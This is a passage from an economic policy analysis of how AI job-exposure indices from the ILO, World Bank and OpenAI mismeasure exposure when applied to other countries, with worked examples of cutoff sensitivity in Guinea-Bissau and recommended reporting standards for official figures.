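Adding log income to the regression can fix this. If the overstatement depends only on income and is linear in log income, the exposure coefficient becomes correct and the income coefficient absorbs the error. Income then appears to affect AI use directly even if it affects use only through exposure, so the economist should not interpret the income coefficient.

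Random error has a different effect. If an exported score equals the local score plus unrelated noise, the estimated link between exposure and AI use across a country's occupations weakens:

> estimated effect = true effect × variance of local scores ÷ (variance of local scores + variance of noise)

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the local scores, a true effect of 10 is estimated as about 8. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that exposure matters less in that country. If a score is instead the correct average for an occupation and individual workers vary around it, the estimated effect is right on average but less precise.

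Errors within a poor country are probably not purely random either. American scores overstate exposure there more for professionals than for cleaners, so the gap between the two groups' scores is too wide. Suppose professionals truly score 0.5 higher than cleaners and use AI 20 percentage points more, which is an effect of 40 points per unit of exposure. If the American scores put the gap at 0.8, the effect appears to be only 25 points. The same scores can therefore exaggerate the importance of exposure between countries and understate it within a poor one.

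### How a small correction removes a twentieth of all jobs

Cutoffs can turn a small error in a score into a large error in a headline. Shop sales assistants make up 5.1% of employment in Guinea-Bissau. In the ILO–NASK index, their tasks have a mean score of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.16. At that mean, an occupation counts as exposed if the two add up to at least 0.5:

> 0.38 + 0.16 = 0.54, so shop assistants count as exposed
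>
> 0.38 − 0.041 + 0.16 = 0.499, so they no longer do

Lowering every task's score by just over 0.04 therefore reduces Guinea-Bissau's exposed share by 5.1 percentage points. In a country where 15% of jobs count as exposed, that is a third of the exposed jobs. The average exposure score across all workers would fall by only 0.051 × 0.041, or about 0.002.

A proportional correction has a stronger effect because it also shrinks the standard deviation. Multiplying every task score by 0.92 is enough to put shop assistants below the line. These margins are approximate because the published means and standard deviations are rounded to two decimals.

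Other common jobs are even closer to the cutoff:

| Occupation | Mean | Standard deviation | Sum | Counts as exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop sales assistants | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Shopkeepers | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Stall and market salespersons | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Car, taxi and van drivers | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Electrical and electronic equipment assemblers | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.47 | No |
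| Heavy truck and lorry drivers | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.46 | No |

The same correction would remove Guinea-Bissau's shopkeepers and market sellers, and also its car, taxi and van drivers, who make up another 1.4% of employment. An upward correction of similar size would add truck drivers and electronics assemblers.

Shop assistants' scores may not need lowering. Local task data showed little change in the exposure of service and sales workers across most income levels, so the correction might be smaller than 0.04 or even go the other way. But with a margin this narrow, the national figure depends on a difference that nobody has measured in Guinea-Bissau.

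Richer countries have a similar problem at the top of the scale. Four of the 13 occupations in the highest category, including general office clerks, have means that round to 0.60, the category's minimum. Lowering these means by 0.02 would move all four down a category, although they would still count as exposed.

### Digital investment and the timing of disruption

The IMF used exposure figures and its index of countries' preparedness for AI to advise on the order of reforms. It recommended that poorer and less prepared countries start with digital infrastructure and skills, and that richer ones put more effort into innovation and regulation. It also called for safety nets and retraining.

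To decide which countries should start with infrastructure, policymakers mainly need to rank them correctly. The known error does little harm here, because local task data put poor countries even further below rich ones in exposure. The advice could still be wrong for an individual country. A country may pay for retraining before its offices have reliable electricity if its exposure is overstated, or leave bank clerks unprotected while it builds networks if its exposure is understated.

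The World Bank makes a more ambitious case for investment. In August 2026, its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) urged governments to close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutional quality. It announced the *World Development Report 2026*, which also recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones.

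The report's job figures appear in Himal Press' *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* (2026):

| | Developing countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs that AI could make meaningfully more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Total | 20.7% | 32.9% |

These figures make AI look favorable for developing countries, which have nearly the same potential benefit as rich countries and less than a third of the automation risk. That conclusion holds only if the national exposure levels are valid, because the share of jobs that could benefit differs by only 2.5 percentage points between the two groups.

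The figures probably use the ILO–NASK scores. The ILO describes *Disruption without Dividend?* as a background study for the World Bank's report, and the high-income total is close to that paper's 32%. If they do use these scores, the 16.2% is particularly sensitive to the cutoff, because shop assistants, market sellers and drivers fall in the categories the paper treats as suited to assistance. If corrections removed occupations with 3% of developing countries' jobs, the potential benefit would fall from 16.2% to 13.2%, and the gap with rich countries would more than double, to 5.5 points.

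Overstating the benefit of AI could lead a government to buy systems for work its employees do not do, while understating it could delay cheap tools that help nurses or farmers. The error matters less for electricity and internet access, which are useful for many other reasons. A finance ministry could justify a power line without any exposure score, but it would need much better evidence to justify an AI system for shops.

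Advice about timing also needs predictive validity. In their World Bank blog post on 25 countries, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber expect disruption to arrive more slowly in developing countries, which would give governments a "window of opportunity" to shape it. Gmyrek and colleagues, by contrast, warn that disruption may arrive before the benefits.

Both forecasts could be partly right, since a country can have few jobs at risk overall and still lose those few quickly. But exposure scores do not measure speed. A government that wrongly trusts the slower forecast loses time to prepare. If it wrongly trusts the faster one, it may spend money helping office workers who have not lost their jobs. Vacancy data and surveys of AI use would help a government choose between the forecasts far more than another exposure score would.

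### Training and social protection

The ILO presents its index as a tool for managing AI's effects on work. Its announcement, *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, stresses that jobs are more likely to change than to disappear. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek and colleagues recommend that governments, employers and workers negotiate how firms introduce the technology.

The scores can help a labour ministry decide which workers to include in those negotiations and where to offer training first, provided they rank occupations correctly within the country. Starting with clerical workers is reasonable almost anywhere, since they also rank highest in local task data. In high-income countries, 9.6% of women and 3.5% of men work in the highest exposure category, so training for clerical workers would mostly reach women.

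Budgeting for social protection requires valid exposure levels and an estimate of how many exposed workers will lose income. The two ILO estimates for low-income countries use the same occupation scores but put exposure at 11% and 15%. If a country with 10 million workers set aside $200 for each one in an exposed job, the programme would cost $220 million at 11% and $300 million at 15%, and neither estimate measures how many of those workers would lose income.

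The errors may soon reach economic forecasts too. The ILO is working with the World Bank to add the same scores to a model of the whole economy, which will simulate how wages, prices and employment adjust. The first application is in Poland, a sensible starting point because Polish workers helped rate the tasks. Applying the model to Ghana with unchanged scores would carry the error in Ghana's estimated exposure into its predicted wages and prices.

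Losing even a small share of jobs to automation could do disproportionate harm in low-income countries. Less than 3% of employment there is in the categories with the greatest automation risk, but Gmyrek and colleagues note that these are often among the better jobs. Poorer governments also have less money to help the workers who lose them.

Gmyrek and colleagues also describe a possible "white-collar bypass", in which poorer countries never create many office jobs because AI takes over the tasks early. Such jobs gave many women in today's rich countries a route into paid work. An index weighted by current employment cannot measure this loss, because the jobs do not exist yet. Suppose 2% of a country's workers have clerical jobs, and the share would reach 8% in 20 years without AI. If AI keeps the share at 2%, the country misses out on clerical jobs for 6% of its workers, even if no clerks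 are dismissed.

The bypass argument is plausible but depends on a forecast of how the economy would have developed without AI. It is a good reason to reconsider plans for schools and office-based industries, but not a reason to raise the exposure scores of existing jobs.

### OpenAI's American framework in Europe

OpenAI, which sells AI products, has adapted an American framework for European governments. It introduced the original in April 2026, in Richmond's *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026). OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) presents the framework as a way to go beyond exposure scores.

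The European version followed in June. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, asks how much of an occupation's work AI could do, whether a person must still deliver it, and whether lower prices would create enough new demand to preserve jobs. The answers put each occupation into one of four groups:

| Expected change | EU employment | US employment |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation potential | 14% | 18% |
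| Likely to reorganise | 27% | 24% |
| May grow with AI | 12% | 12% |
| Less immediate change | 47% | 46% |

Richmond treats technical exposure as the most transferable part and carries it over from O\*NET, but makes new estimates of the need for human workers and the response of demand from European job descriptions and institutions. This division is sensible because licensing rules and public budgets differ between countries. But it assumes that European and American workers in matched occupations do similar tasks.

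The crosswalk is looser than that assumption requires. Of its 4,210 links between occupations, only 498 (12%) are exact matches, while 2,053 (49%) are broad ones. Richmond gives exact matches a weight of 1 and broad ones 0.7. These weights matter when an occupation has several American matches, but at least half of the European occupations have only one. If the weights form an ordinary average, a single broad match passes on its full American score:

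> (0.7 × American score) ÷ 0.7 = American score

Richmond also chose the cutoff to match American results. Occupations with under 50% exposure go into the group with less immediate change because 50% best reproduced the American split between lower and higher exposure. The framework therefore can't test whether that split is right for Europe. Richmond attributes the difference between 14% and 18% to Europe's mix of occupations, but the cutoff and the estimates of human necessity and demand also changed, which complicates the comparison.

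Richmond did test how the framework distributes workers within broad occupation groups, by replacing the estimated distribution with Finland's actual four-digit employment data. None of the four shares changed by more than 0.85 percentage points. This is evidence that borrowing an occupational mix can work for a rich European country, but it does not guarantee a match for Romania or Bulgaria. It also doesn't show whether Finnish workers do the same tasks as American workers.

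The framework's proposed uses include national readiness plans, training, career guidance and income support. Choosing which occupations to monitor requires a valid ranking, and there is reasonably good evidence for one within Europe. Deciding who receives income support also requires evidence that the framework's groups predict what happens to workers. Richmond acknowledges that the European version of the framework, unlike the American one, has not been checked against actual AI use.

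If the framework wrongly puts an occupation in the high-automation group, a government may steer young people away from a job with good prospects. Workers whose occupation is wrongly placed in the group with less immediate change may get no help until employers start cutting jobs. Small errors can also change how countries rank. The high-automation share ranges from about 9% in Latvia and Lithuania to 17% in Germany and Greece, but 16 of the 27 member states fall between 12% and 14%. EU funding should not depend on how those 16 rank against each other.

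### Misdirected money or a late warning

One side of the policy debate emphasises the harm done by overstating AI exposure. Poorer governments have little money, and a training programme for office workers competes for that money with schools, clinics and electricity.

Others worry more about reacting too late. OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026) notes that major changes show up in employment statistics only after firms and workers have begun to adapt. Richmond calls the European framework an early-warning tool, and a rough ranking can be enough for that. UN News (2025) reports that regions with low exposure, including sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, could still face significant disruption. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño likewise caution that low delegability is not the same as protection.

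American scores may even work better than local ones as a warning, because they suggest how exposed a job could become if local work came to resemble American work. A Ghanaian accountant who works mostly on paper today may use much the same software as an American one in ten years. But the scores don't show when this change might happen, and the job may develop differently. A ministry could publish the local score as its estimate for today and the American score as a scenario for the future.

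The right balance depends on what the government plans to buy:

> preparing a worker is worthwhile if chance of harm × loss prevented > cost

Suppose a $200 course would prevent a $1,000 loss for a worker whose job AI disrupts. The course is worthwhile if the chance of disruption is above 20%. If overstated exposure leads officials to put that chance at 25% when it is 15%, they will waste money on the course. Now suppose monitoring vacancies costs $1 per worker and would prevent a $100 loss by giving earlier notice of disruption. Monitoring is worthwhile at any chance above 1%, so the same mistake would not change the decision.

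Exported scores are therefore good enough for cheap, easily reversed steps, such as adding questions about AI to a labour force survey or talking to employers of clerical staff, but they are a poor basis for closing a college course or setting a national benefits budget. In the preface to Richmond, OpenAI's chief economist warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. Governments can guard against both errors by monitoring early and committing large sums only when local evidence supports the spending.

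### What official users should report

An official figure should come with enough detail for another analyst to reproduce it and see which choices matter. At a minimum, a ministry or international organisation should publish the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Task source | Whose work the descriptions cover, who or what rated the tasks, and how the index weights them |
| Crosswalk | The table and its version, the rule for splitting occupations, the share of weak matches and the occupations without a score |
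| Dates | Separate dates for the AI capabilities, task descriptions, employment data and any internet data |
| Unit and cutoff | Whether the figure counts jobs or tasks, the rule for calling a job exposed, and employment close to the cutoff |
| Borrowed data | The source of any missing occupational detail and the share of employment it affects |
| Range across indices | The same national calculation with several sets of scores |

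A report's publication date can hide large differences in the age of its data. A report published in 2026 might combine a 2025 AI rating with a task survey from 2013 and employment data from 2021. Readers need all three dates to judge whether its exposure figure is likely to be too high or too low.

Employment near the cutoff should be reported separately, because it is more informative to a minister than an extra decimal place. For Guinea-Bissau, a statistical office could say in one sentence that shop assistants, who make up 5.1% of employment, count as exposed but would not if their scores were 0.05 lower.

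To report a range across indices, the analyst should keep the employment data, unit and crosswalk fixed and change only the scores. A range from the ILO's 11% for low-income countries to the delegability index's 22.5% would partly reflect the difference between counting jobs and counting tasks. Where indices use different scales, a range of ranks is safer. For example, secretaries might rank between second and fifth among a country's 40 occupation groups under every index tested.

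Analysts should also report this range separately from statistical confidence intervals, which can make an estimate look much more certain than it is. For example, changing the AI model that rates the tasks moved the delegability index's world figure far outside its interval. The range should include at least one index that does not rely on O\*NET.

Gmyrek and colleagues suggest applying their scoring system to other countries' task lists, as they did with Poland's. A statistical office in a country with its own detailed job descriptions could score them this way, ask local workers which of the tasks they do, and publish the result beside the imported score. The comparison would show which occupations need a correction, and officials could start with those that employ the most people or have scores closest to a cutoff.
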